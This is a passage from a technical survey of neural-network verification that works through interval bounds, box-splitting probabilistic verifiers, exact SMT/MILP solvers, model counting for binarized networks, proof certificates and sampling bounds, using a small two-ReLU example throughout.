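Relaxation is usually inexact. Singh and colleagues work through a small network in which one neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds this neuron by 4 and DeepPoly bounds it by 3, but the true maximum is 2. DeepPoly still proves the specification that the network's first output always exceeds its second. The ranges it computes for the two outputs overlap, at 1 to 5.5 and 0 to 2, but both outputs contain the same ReLU term. This term cancels when DeepPoly subtracts the second output's formula from the first's, leaving a difference of at least 1.

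The approach also works for functions that are not piecewise linear. Zhang and colleagues give upper and lower lines for the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the arctangent, and describe the early exact solvers Reluplex and Planet as limited to ReLU. This gives some support to Wing's view that methods over continuous domains fit learned models, because a smooth curve has no finite list of linear cases to search. CROWN also lets the upper and lower lines have different slopes, whereas the earlier method Fast-Lin makes them parallel. With this change, Zhang and colleagues could prove that disturbances up to 26% larger were harmless.

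Ranges can describe rotations of an image as well as independent changes to each pixel. To prove robustness to rotations, Singh and colleagues divide the range of angles into small intervals, enclose all the images that each interval can produce, and run DeepPoly on each enclosure.

### Training a network to have tight bounds

How loose the bounds are depends partly on the network, and developers can train for tightness. Gowal and colleagues do this by adding the interval bounds to the quantity that training minimises:

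loss = κ × (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores)

The worst-case scores use the lower bound for the correct label and the upper bound for every other label. Training starts with κ = 1 and a disturbance ε of 0. It then gradually lowers κ to 0.5 and raises ε to the target value or beyond, because training is unstable if the bounds have full weight from the start.

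Gowal and colleagues measured the verified error rate, which is the share of test images that the network gets wrong or for which the verifier cannot rule out an error when each pixel changes by up to ε. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.3, their method had a rate of 8.05%, compared with 19.32% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the rate fell from 78.22% to 67.96% with ε = 8/255. Surprisingly, training with the simplest bounds, which are loose on most networks, produced better results than training with tighter bounds that need more computation.

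These rates estimate how often a model violates a specification that combines both quantifiers. Sampling covers the random choice of image, and bounds cover every disturbance within ε.

The results support interval methods, but they have limits. An error rate of 68% is far too high for real use. Gowal and colleagues used intervals to train the network but computed the final error rates with an exact MILP solver, allowing ten minutes per image. Training with intervals also doesn't help someone who has to verify a network that another developer has already trained.

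### Why boxes suit probability

None of this yet involves the input distribution D, and the strongest reason to use boxes appears only when it does. A box is a set in which each input has its own range. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is a product with one factor per input:

P(box) = [F1(b1) − F1(a1)] × [F2(b2) − F2(a2)] × …

Here input i ranges from ai to bi, and Fi(t) is the probability that input i is at most t. The probability of a region with slanted or curved sides usually has no exact formula, even when D is simple.

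Suppose a program divides the input space into boxes that do not overlap, and bounds the satisfaction function g on each. A box is good if the lower bound on g is at least 0, so that the property surely holds throughout. It is bad if the upper bound is below 0, so that the property surely fails throughout. Otherwise it is undecided. Then

P(all good boxes) ≤ P[g(x, f(x)) ≥ 0] ≤ 1 − P(all bad boxes)

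The program starts from the trivial bounds 0 and 1. Each good box adds its probability to the lower bound, and each bad box subtracts its probability from the upper bound. The remaining gap is the total probability of the undecided boxes.

Loose bounds are less of a problem for probabilistic specifications than for universal ones. A single undecided box, however small, prevents a proof of a universal specification, but with a probabilistic specification it only adds its own probability to the gap between the upper and lower bounds. The program can therefore leave the hardest boxes undecided if their total probability is small enough.

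The two-ReLU example shows this with plain interval arithmetic. The property is "the output is at most 0.5", D is uniform on the unit square, and the true probability is 0.75. Divide the square into a grid of smaller squares with side h. Interval arithmetic gives an output range of [0, 2h] for a square on the diagonal, and [(k − 1)h, (k + 1)h] for a square k columns away from it. Counting the squares of each kind gives:

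| Boxes | Good | Bad | Undecided | Bounds on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 to 1 |
| 16 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| 64 | 44 | 12 | 8 | 0.6875 to 0.8125 |
| 256 | 184 | 56 | 16 | 0.71875 to 0.78125 |

The table counts a box as bad if its output range starts at exactly 0.5, such as 0.5 to 1. This does not affect the bounds, because the output equals 0.5 only on two line segments, which have probability zero. A box whose range ends at 0.5 is good without this allowance, because an output of exactly 0.5 satisfies the property.

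With four boxes, interval arithmetic proves nothing. With 256 boxes, the lower bound exceeds 0.7 and the upper bound is below 0.8. This proves the statement "at most 0.5 with probability at least 0.7" and refutes the same statement with 0.8 in place of 0.7, even though 16 boxes are still undecided. Linear relaxation helps only on the four-box grid, where it proves the two diagonal boxes good and raises the lower bound to 0.5. With 16 or more boxes, both methods give the same verdicts, because interval arithmetic also proves the diagonal boxes good and the network is linear on all the others.

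The verdict on a box depends on the network and the property but not on D. If D changes, the program can keep the verdicts and add up new probabilities. Suppose the two inputs are still independent, but each now falls in the four quarters of its range with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The same 16 verdicts then give bounds of 0.70 and 0.92, without running the network again. This is useful when engineers doubt their estimate of D or expect D to change.

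### The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues

A uniform grid wastes effort, because it goes on dividing boxes that the program has already decided. Boetius and colleagues combine the box method with branch and bound to avoid this. Their algorithm starts with one box that covers the whole input space, and then repeats five steps:

1. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probability, as many as the hardware can process in one batch.
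2. Bound g on each of them with CROWN or a similar method.
3. Prune the boxes that turn out to be good or bad, so that the program never looks at them again.
4. Update the lower and upper bounds on the probability.
5. Split each selected box that is still undecided into two.

Likely boxes come first because deciding them would narrow the gap between the bounds most. The bounds are valid after every round, so a user can stop at any time and keep the current result. For example, the bounds on the violation rate of one ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network narrowed from 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds to 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour.

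On the two-ReLU example, suppose for simplicity that each split cuts a square into four. The program bounds 1 square, then 4, then 16. Only 4 of those 16 are undecided, so it splits them and bounds the 16 parts. Of these, 8 are undecided, so it bounds their 32 parts. After 69 squares in total, it has the same bounds as the 256-box grid. It could stop after 53, when the lower bound passes 0.7. Undecided squares occur only along the two lines where the output is 0.5, so their number doubles each time the side halves, while the number of squares in the grid quadruples. The saving is smaller when there are many inputs, because the boundary then also has many dimensions.

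The splitting rule depends on the type of input. The program cuts a bounded continuous range in half. It cuts a range that is unbounded on both sides at 0, and a range from a positive number to infinity at twice that number or at 1, whichever is larger. The unbounded remainder soon becomes so improbable that the program stops selecting it. The program splits whole-number inputs such as age the same way, with rounding. For a category such as occupation, it puts a single value in one part and the rest in the other.

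The program also has to choose which input to split. It can always split the input with the widest range, or it can try splitting each input, use plain interval arithmetic to estimate how much each split would help, and choose the best. Boetius and colleagues found the second option faster in practice. Plain intervals are therefore useful even in an algorithm whose main bounds come from CROWN, because they are quick enough to compute for every trial split.

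Intervals appear a third time when the specification combines several probabilities. For demographic parity, the algorithm bounds the four probabilities p1 to p4 in parallel and then applies interval arithmetic to the formula that combines them. Take the earlier example, in which the network approves 30% of disadvantaged applicants and 40% of the others. The probabilities p2 = 0.4 and p4 = 0.6 depend only on who applies, and one split on group membership finds them exactly. Suppose that after some rounds p1 lies between 0.11 and 0.13, and p3 between 0.23 and 0.25. The smallest possible ratio is

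(0.11 × 0.6)/(0.4 × 0.25) = 0.66

and the largest, from 0.13 and 0.23, is about 0.85. The threshold of 0.8 lies between them, so the verdict is unknown and the algorithm continues. Once p1 is between 0.117 and 0.123 and p3 between 0.237 and 0.243, the ratio is at most 0.78. This proves that the network violates demographic parity, and nobody had to compute either approval rate exactly.

The input region does not have to be a box either. If linear constraints define it, the program can enclose it in a box and compute

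P[property holds | constraints hold] = P[both hold] / P[constraints hold]

from two probabilities that it bounds in the usual way. It must first check that the constraints hold with positive probability.

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, describe a way to obtain probabilities from linear bounds without boxes. If g(x, f(x)) is at least a·x + b for every input, then

P[g(x, f(x)) ≥ 0] ≥ P[a·x + b ≥ 0]

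When the inputs are normally distributed, the linear bound a·x + b is normal too, even if the inputs are correlated. The box method needs an extra linear layer to handle such correlations. If the linear bound has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, for example, the property holds with probability at least 0.977 minus the small probability of inputs outside the bounded region where the linear bound is valid. Without splitting, the method is sound but incomplete. Wang and Tsiotras make it complete for ReLU networks by splitting on the sign of a neuron's input instead of dividing the input space.

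### Why the algorithm is sound, and when it finishes

The soundness proof first shows that the bounds on each box are valid. For interval arithmetic, this follows from what Boetius and colleagues call the fundamental theorem of interval analysis, which guarantees that the computed range contains every value the function takes on the box. Valid bounds ensure that the good boxes all lie inside the region where the property holds, so their total probability cannot exceed that region's probability. Likewise, the bad boxes all lie where the property fails. In exact arithmetic, the true probability therefore always lies between the two bounds. The proof does not account for rounding errors.

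Completeness requires more. Boetius and colleagues prove it under conditions on the algorithm and on the specification. The algorithm must meet three:

- The bounds on g must close in on its true value as a box shrinks to a point.
- Splitting must eventually shrink every side of a box.
- Selection must eventually reach every box with positive probability.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that part of the region where g is positive had positive probability and stayed undecided forever. Repeated selection and splitting would eventually produce a small box inside it. On a small enough box the bounds on g are nearly exact, so the lower bound would be positive and the program would prune the box as good, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies where g is negative, so the gap between the two probability bounds shrinks towards zero.

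Interval arithmetic meets the first condition because the width of its output range is at most a fixed multiple of the box's width. In the two-ReLU example, the output range for a square of side h always has width 2h. The condition is less obvious for CROWN, because its bounds can get worse when a box shrinks. If a ReLU's input lies between −3 and 2, the lower line is 0, and so is the lower bound. If the range shrinks to between −1 and 2, the lower line becomes z and the lower bound falls to −1. Boetius and colleagues show that CROWN still meets the condition by constructing a cruder interval method whose range always contains CROWN's and shrinks to a point as the box does.

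The best-performing rule for choosing which input to split does not meet the second condition, because it could go on forever without splitting one of the inputs. Periodically splitting the longest side restores the guarantee, and Boetius and colleagues report comparable speed. Their main experiments use the rule without this correction, so the completeness proof applies to a slightly different algorithm from the one they tested.

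The specification must also not hold with exact equality, and g must not be exactly 0 on a region with positive probability, since the lower bounds there might approach 0 from below without reaching it. In the two-ReLU example, "at most 0.5 with probability at least 0.75" is true, but no grid can prove it, because on a grid of squares with side h, the bounds on the probability are 0.75 − h/2 and 0.75 + h/2, and the lower bound never reaches 0.75.

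Boetius and colleagues consider these conditions mild because an engineer can tighten a threshold by an arbitrarily small amount. If the threshold is 0.751 instead of 0.75, the specification is false, and squares of side 1/512 are small enough to refute it. A uniform grid of that size has 262,144 squares, but a program that splits only undecided squares computes bounds for about 2,000. This refutes only the tightened specification, and the original remains unproved. The difference rarely matters, because few people who require a probability of 0.75 care whether the true value is 0.75 or 0.7501.

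### Pushing distributions through the network

The box method calculates with ranges inside the network and uses probabilities only at the end. An alternative is to carry the distribution itself from layer to layer, which is a form of probabilistic abstract interpretation. Abstract interpretation is the general theory of running a program on descriptions of sets instead of single values, and interval arithmetic and DeepPoly are both examples. The probabilistic version extends these descriptions to include how likely the values are.

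A simple description is a list of ranges with a probability for each, which mathematicians call a Dempster–Shafer structure. The grid of 16 boxes yields one for the output of the two-ReLU network, since boxes with the same output range can share an entry:

| Output range | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.125 |

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues define two quantities for such a list. The belief in a set of outputs is the total probability of the ranges that lie wholly inside it, and the plausibility is the total probability of the ranges that overlap it. The true probability lies between them. For "at most 0.5", the belief is 0.625 and the plausibility is 0.875, if we again ignore the range that only touches 0.5. These are the same bounds as before, but the list also gives bounds for other thresholds. For "at most 0.8", the bounds are 0.875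 and 1, and the true value is 0.96.

This list is reliable because each box went through the whole network as a unit. A method that describes every neuron separately has to account for the dependence between neurons, which arises even when the inputs are independent. In the two-ReLU network, each ReLU is positive with probability 0.5, but the two are never positive together. If we treated them as independent, both would be positive with probability 0.25, and the probability of an output of at most 0.5 would be 0.711 instead of 0.75. Wang and Tsiotras note that one existing method, which computes output distributions from characteristic functions, assumes independence in every layer. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues avoid this assumption by tracking limits on the dependence as well as the ranges, which leads to the exponential growth described earlier.

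Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, propose two other descriptions and illustrate them with small examples. The first is a formula fitted to the distribution. They fit a sum of three bell-shaped curves to 13 data points with known probabilities, trying all 286 ways of choosing three of the points as centres. A layer that computes 2x + 1 then turns the fitted formula y(x) into y((x − 1)/2). If y is a probability density, the result must also be halved, because the layer spreads the same probability over twice the length.

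This substitution requires an invertible layer, and ReLU is not invertible because it sends every negative input to 0. Each ReLU in the two-ReLU network outputs exactly 0 half the time, and no smooth curve can represent that much probability at a single point.

Their second description groups the inputs into clusters. Each cluster's centre carries the probability of the whole cluster, and the program runs only the centres through the network. This takes little computation and works for any layer, but it does not give bounds. For example, if the unit square is divided into left and right halves with centres (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5), the two-ReLU network outputs 0.25 for both centres. The estimated probability that the output is at most 0.5 is therefore 1, but the true probability is 0.75. Zhang and Wiklicky hope to show that most data stay within a desired region and to help people see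 how data move through a network. Clusters are enough for the second purpose, but the first would also need a bound on how far the output can vary within each cluster. Interval arithmetic computes such a bound for a box.

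## The case for exact solvers

A ReLU network is affine within each of its linear regions, so a method that analyzes the regions one at a time avoids the looseness of interval arithmetic and linear relaxation. The exact violation rate is the sum, over all regions, of the probability of the part of each region where the property fails.

A defender of exact solvers can also accept Wing's premise but reject the conclusion. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, a few months before Wing's talk, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) started from the same premise, that training is a random process and that designers usually claim only that a network behaves well with high probability. They concluded that a verifier should count violations instead of checking whether one exists, and they built their counter on a SAT solver.

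### Searching through the linear cases

A ReLU is active if its input is at least 0, and inactive otherwise. Once a solver has chosen a case for every ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the simplex method, a standard procedure for such systems, can decide whether any input violates the specification. A general-purpose SMT solver may have to try all 2ⁿ combinations of cases for n ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported in *Reluplex* that this worst case also occurs in practice, and designed a solver that delays these choices as long as it can.

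Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for the value that goes in and one for the value that comes out. It starts from a trial assignment and repairs one broken constraint at a time. The two variables of a ReLU may disagree for a while, just as a variable in the simplex method may temporarily lie outside its bounds. In the two-ReLU network, let z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2 − x1 be the inputs to the ReLUs, r1 and r2 their outputs, and y = r1 + r2 the output of the network. Suppose we ask for a point of the unit square where y is at least 0.6. With every variable at 0 to begin with, the search might go like this:

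1. y is too small, so raise it to 0.6.
2. y no longer equals r1 + r2, so raise r1 to 0.6.
3. r1 no longer equals ReLU(z1), so raise z1 to 0.6.
4. z1 no longer equals x1 − x2, so raise x1 to 0.6.
5. z2 no longer equals x2 − x1, so lower it to −0.6. Its ReLU still outputs 0, and every constraint now holds.

The solver has found the point (0.6, 0), which refutes "at most 0.5", without choosing a case for either ReLU.

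Repairs alone cannot show that no solution exists. Katz and colleagues let Reluplex repair a ReLU five times before it splits on that ReLU and checks each case separately. Suppose we want to prove that the output never reaches 1.1. If the first ReLU is active, then z1 ≥ 0, so z2 = −z1 ≤ 0 and the second ReLU contributes nothing. The output is x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If the first ReLU is inactive, the output is x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. One split therefore settles both ReLUs, and the solver examines two cases instead of four.

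The saving can be much larger in a real network. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs tightened the bounds enough to fix the rest. For 42 of the ACAS Xu networks, they proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. Each network has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, but the 42 proofs took 52,080 splits in total. Reluplex also analyses each contradiction to find which splits it can undo. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it discards the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

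Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current solver, which adds up how far the current assignment violates each ReLU constraint and tries to reduce the total to zero. When it has to split, it picks the ReLU with the largest effect on that total. Marabou also runs bound propagation, by default DeepPoly or CROWN, each time it enters a new branch, and uses the tighter bounds in the search. Other work still extends the original algorithm. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, adapts it to the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

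### The choice as an integer variable

A MILP solver represents the choice of case by a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode a ReLU with input z between l and u, and output r, as

r ≥ z, r ≥ 0, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a is 1, the constraints force r to equal z. If a is 0, they force r to be 0 and z to be at most 0. A ReLU whose bounds already show which case applies is stable and needs no such variable. The number of whole-number variables is therefore the number of unstable ReLUs, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out, and this may be far below the size of the network.

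The solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that it can solve quickly. In the two-ReLU network, l = −1 and u = 1, so the last two constraints are r ≤ a and r ≤ z + 1 − a. Adding them gives r ≤ (z + 1)/2, which is the upper line from linear relaxation. The first linear program therefore gives the same bound as CROWN, an output of at most 1. If this bound does not settle the specification, the solver sets one a to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, and solves a new linear program in each. No approximation is left once every a is fixed at 0 or 1.

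Loose values for l and u make the search longer. With −10 and 10 in place of −1 and 1, the encoding is still correct, but the first linear program allows an output of 10, so the solver has to branch to prove that the output is at most 1. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes this type of encoding as compact but prone to weak relaxations. To limit branching, Tjeng and colleagues bound each ReLU with interval arithmetic, and use slower linear programs only where the intervals don't settle whether the ReLU is active. On a digit classifier trained for robustness, their solver explored an average of 1.91 branches per image, and none for at least half of the images. The average rose to about 650 when they computed the bounds for all possible images instead of only the permitted disturbances of a single image.

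Exact search therefore gets much of its speed from intervals, and interval methods also benefit from exact solvers. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier based on bound propagation, uses a MILP encoding for smaller networks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Learning from conflicts

Modern SAT solvers rely on conflict-driven clause learning. When a solver runs into a contradiction, it works out which of its choices caused it, and adds a new condition, called a clause, that forbids this combination from then on. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, brings this technique to neural networks. Its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues places it in the standard architecture for SMT solvers, where a SAT engine proposes truth values and a second component checks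 whether the numbers permit them. For a ReLU network, the truth values say which ReLUs are active. The search goes through a cycle:

1. The SAT engine chooses a case for an undecided ReLU, along with any cases that the existing clauses then force.
2. The second component bounds the network's output under these choices, with help from a linear-programming solver.
3. If the bounds rule out a violation, the solver identifies the choices responsible and learns a clause that forbids them.
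4. It goes back to the last point where the new clause makes a difference, and continues from there.

The cycle ends when the solver finds a real counterexample or when the clauses leave no combination to try.

Suppose the solver has made ReLUs 3 and 8 active and ReLU 12 inactive, and the bounds rule out a violation. If the choice for ReLU 8 didn't contribute to this result, the new clause is "3 is inactive or 12 is active". This removes a quarter of all combinations, regardless of the states of the hundreds of other ReLUs. Ordinary branch and bound may have to rediscover the same conflict in every branch where ReLU 3 is active and ReLU 12 is inactive. NeuralSAT makes Wing's contrast between interval analysis and SAT hard to maintain, because it uses a form of interval analysis inside a search borrowed from SAT solvers.

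### From one point to a probability

The methods described so far answer yes-or-no questions. To show that the two-ReLU network can exceed 0.5, a solver returns a single point, such as (1, 0), but not the probability of exceeding 0.5. Excluding that point and running the solver again would not help, because infinitely many other points violate the property and each has probability zero. To measure the violation rate, a solver must work with whole regions.

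For this network, the case where x1 is at least x2 contains the violating triangle at (1, 0), and the other case contains the one at (0, 1). Each triangle has area 1/8. The two remaining combinations, with both ReLUs active or both inactive, can occur only on the diagonal, which has no area. The total violating area is therefore exactly 1/4, which proves the specification "at most 0.5 with probability at least 0.75", something no grid of boxes could do, however fine.

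A larger network has too many regions to list in advance, so a practical tool has to find them as it runs. *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks* (Converse, Filieri and colleagues, 2020) does this with symbolic execution, which runs a program while recording the conditions under which it would take the same path again. The paper's tool, SpaceScanner, runs the network on a concrete input and collects the constraints that describe the network's response. It skips inputs whose response it has already recorded, and bounds the probability of each new region as tightly as the user wants.

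Suppose SpaceScanner's first input to the two-ReLU network is (0.9, 0.2). The first ReLU is active and the second is inactive, as they are at every point with x1 > x2. That half of the square contains a violating triangle of area 0.125 and a safe part of area 0.375. After one run, the probability that the property holds therefore lies between 0.375 and 0.875. A second run, on an input from the other half, brings both bounds to 0.75. Two regions give the exact answer here, whereas 256 boxes left a gap of 0.0625.

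The regions are polytopes (convex shapes with flat sides) because each ReLU adds one linear inequality. A layer of five ReLUs can produce 32 of them, as in the small ACAS Xu network that *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) examines. The regions can also be found without symbolic execution. The verifier NNV can build the complete set of counterexample inputs for a network, according to its developers' description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues. Integrating D over that set would give the violation rate.

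Integration is the difficult step because a polytope's probability usually has no exact formula. One tool built on an exact solver avoids this problem by using boxes, as Boetius and colleagues do.

### Boxes chosen by a solver

FairSquare, described in *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017), uses an SMT solver to find boxes that fit inside a region, such as the set of minority applicants who get hired. It first writes the region as a formula. It then constructs a second formula whose unknowns are the edges of a box and which requires every point in the box to satisfy the first, so any solution is a box inside the region. FairSquare adds the box's probability to a running total, adds a constraint that later boxes can't overlap it, and runs the solver again to find another. The total is a lower bound on the region's probability. Doing the same for the region's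 complement gives an upper bound.

In the violating triangle near (1, 0), the largest box runs from 0.75 to 1 in x1 and from 0 to 0.25 in x2. It covers half of the triangle and leaves two smaller triangles. The solver can then find a smaller box in each of these, and so on. Seven boxes in each violating triangle, 14 altogether, show that the violation rate is at least 0.21875. The uniform grid needed 56 bad squares for the same bound. But no finite number of boxes fills a triangle, so FairSquare approaches 0.25 without reaching it.

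The solver will not necessarily return the largest box. Without further constraints, it might return single points, which are boxes with zero probability, and make no progress. Albarghouthi and colleagues therefore approximate the distribution of each input by a step function, because an SMT solver can handle the area under a step function with linear arithmetic. They require the range of every input in the box to have at least a certain approximate probability, and lower this threshold when no such box remains. A crude step function may slow FairSquare down, but the bounds remain correct because FairSquare computes each box's probability from the true distribution.

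One example used to illustrate FairSquare is a small program that hires applicants who went to a top-five college or have enough experience relative to their college's rank. The program never reads an applicant's ethnicity, but in the population model, minority applicants attend colleges ranked five places lower than they otherwise would. FairSquare proved that the minority's hiring rate was less than 0.9 times that of other applicants. When the program was changed to give experience five times as much weight, FairSquare proved that the ratio was above 0.9. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), which presents a competing tool based on sampling, acknowledges that FairSquare's guarantee is stronger in theory because it never responds incorrectly.

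Weighted model integration is a more general way to combine logic with probability. It uses a logical solver to list the consistent combinations of truth values, integrates a weight function over the real-valued inputs that belong to each, and adds the results:

probability = Σ over combinations of ∫ (density of D) dx

For the two-ReLU network and the event "the output exceeds 0.5", the truth values indicate which ReLUs are active, and the sum is 1/8 + 1/8. *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (2023) applies the method to fairness and computes the ratio itself, whereas FairSquare only certifies whether it exceeds a threshold. The integration program in that experiment uses random sampling with no guarantee on its relative error, so the computed ratio is approximate even though the logical reasoning is exact. Morettin and colleagues developed a general and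 sound probabilistic verifier from the same idea but, according to Boetius and colleagues, published neither code nor run times. For now, the approach is more a demonstration of expressiveness than a practical rival to branch and bound.

### Counting violations in binarized networks

A binarized neural network computes entirely with bits. Each neuron adds up its inputs with weights of 1 or −1, adds a whole-number constant, and outputs 1 if the result is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. Engineers use such networks on small devices because they need little memory. A SAT solver can represent one exactly because there are no real numbers to approximate. Wing's objection to SAT, that learned models call for continuous methods, therefore does not apply to these networks.

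With n input bits there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and if all are equally likely, the violation rate is the number of violating inputs divided by 2ⁿ. Counting the violating inputs is called model counting, because logicians call a solution of a formula a model. Baluta and colleagues translate the network and the property into a single formula. The translation adds auxiliary variables, which could make the count too high if one input corresponded to several solutions. They therefore prove that the translation preserves the count when solutions with the same input values are counted only once.

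Exact counting is generally much harder than deciding whether a solution exists, so the tool NPAQ estimates the number of solutions. It adds random constraints, such as "an odd number of these variables are true", each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough are left for a SAT solver to list. If 10 solutions remain after 12 constraints, the estimate is 10 × 2¹² = 40,960. For a network with 20 input bits, the estimated violation rate is then 40,960/2²⁰, or about 3.9%.

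The user chooses two parameters, ε and δ, and the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. In the terminology of Boetius and colleagues, this method is only "probably sound", although it calls an exact solver at every step. Its advantage is that the error is relative to the count, so an estimate within a factor of two is informative even if the true rate is one in a billion.

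Baluta and colleagues used the counts to compare networks. Two defences that train a network on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause errors, left it less robust than ordinary training did. They also examined networks that give an attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a hidden trigger pattern. The attack's success rate on test images could differ considerably from its success rate over all inputs containing the trigger. Both rates are correct, but they refer to different input distributions. NPAQ weights all inputs equally, and most bit patterns look nothing like a photograph or a census record. The researchers left weighted counting, which would allow other choices of D, to future work.

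### Definite answers and richer questions

Given enough time, a complete solver never returns "unknown". Tjeng and colleagues could therefore determine exactly how a digit classifier performed on a test set when an attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.1. Their solver found a change that caused an error for 4.38% of the images and proved that none exists for the others. An incomplete method would have given only an upper bound on that percentage. The solver also produced an altered image for each failure, which bound propagation cannot do without splitting or a separate search.

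Exact solvers can also check complicated logical conditions. Wu and colleagues describe how Marabou was used to verify Decima, a network that schedules jobs on a shared computer cluster. The property was that users cannot get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs, so checking it requires comparing the network's behaviour on true and false statements. Marabou proved the property for the vast majority of the job profiles examined and found violations for some. Other researchers used Marabou to look for infinite loops in a robot's navigation by checking whether the robot could return to the same state within a fixed number of steps.

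Discrete inputs, such as occupation, also suit a logical solver. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a condition that no applicant is both a woman and a priest. A solver can add this condition as one more clause, while a box-based method has to split on both inputs before it can discard the impossible combination.

This advantage has narrowed. The 2026 competition introduced a new specification language that allows nonlinear conditions and properties involving several networks. Ladner and colleagues report that most of the tools could handle most of the new files. One of them, PyRAT, uses interval methods but also tracks linear relations between values, and its developers credit those relations for its success with properties that compare networks. Smooth activation functions are difficult for exact solvers. Marabou now supports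 the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent by adding linear pieces where it needs more precision, but its completeness guarantee covers only piecewise-linear functions.

### Proofs that another program can check

A claim that no counterexample exists rests on a long computation, and a single bug in that computation can invalidate the claim. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* that tools in the annual competition have repeatedly given wrong answers. Developers of SAT solvers faced the same problem and made their programs write out a proof, which a much simpler program then checks, so users have to trust only the checker.

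Marabou can produce such proofs for networks with real-valued weights. They rest on the Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. If a system of them has no solution, some weighted sum of the inequalities is an obvious contradiction. Take the claim that the two-ReLU network never reaches 1.1, in the case where x1 is at least x2. The inequalities are

x1 − x2 ≥ 1.1, −x1 ≥ −1, x2 ≥ 0

and their sum is 0 ≥ 0.1. A checker only has to do the addition. The full proof is a tree with a node for each split and a contradiction of this kind at the end of every branch. For the bounds that Marabou deduces from ReLUs along the way, the proof includes further sums that justify them.

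Checking matters for exact solvers because many are not fully exact. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports unsound results from several leading verifiers and proposes a solver that accounts for rounding throughout. In 2024, Marabou's proof mode did not yet support some of the solver's features, such as parallel solving, and a formally verified proof checker was still under development. A year later, Yang and colleagues wrote that no fully verified checker existed for ordinary neural networks. The 2026 competition rules describe how the organisers test counterexamples, but do not require a proof from a tool that reports a property as true.

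Verification of binarized networks is more advanced. Earlier tools translated each neuron into many clauses, so a network of a few hundred neurons could produce a formula with millions of clauses. Yang and colleagues instead built a SAT solver that handles each neuron directly by tracking how many of its inputs are true and how many are undecided. For example, if a neuron outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are true, and the solver has assigned 0 to the output and true to one input, it infers that the other two are false. The solver records each relevant deduction as one line of a proof. The proof checker has been formally verified down to its machine code.

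The researchers tested the solver on 960 robustness problems. In 125 of these, no adversarial input exists, and the checker confirmed the proof for 124 of them, compared with 77 for the best alternative. In the other 835, an adversarial input does exist. Knowing only that one exists reveals little about how robust the network is, so the researchers counted the adversarial inputs. They obtained certified counts for 86% of the counting problems, compared with 4% for the earlier method. Each certificate records the random constraints, the solutions that satisfied them, and a proof that there were no others. It shows that the counter ran correctly, but not that its random choices produced an accurate count. With the experiment's settings, a count had at least a 0.8 probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. While building the checker, the researchers found a bug in their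 solver that would have been hard to find with conventional testing.

For probabilities over real-valued inputs, FairSquare's list of boxes can serve as a certificate. Albarghouthi and colleagues suggest that an outside party could check that each box lies in the correct region and recompute the probabilities. The good and bad boxes from an interval method could also serve as a certificate, provided that the checker recomputes the bounds with safe rounding.

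## The case for sampling

The direct way to check a specification about a probability is to estimate that probability by sampling. Interval methods and exact solvers need the network's weights and a rule for each of its operations. Sampling needs neither, so it also works on networks with random weights and on models that users can only query over the internet.

### How many draws are enough

Let p be the probability that the property holds, and let p̂ be the share of n independent draws on which it holds. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits the chance that p̂ misses p by more than a margin t:

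P[|p̂ − p| > t] ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

To keep this chance below α, a tester therefore needs

n ≥ ln(2/α)/(2t²)

In the two-ReLU example, p is 0.75 for the property "the output is at most 0.5". Estimating p to within 0.01 (t = 0.01) at 99.9% confidence (α = 0.001) takes about 38,000 draws. The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, so a network that reads a photograph needs as many draws as one with two inputs, although each run takes longer.

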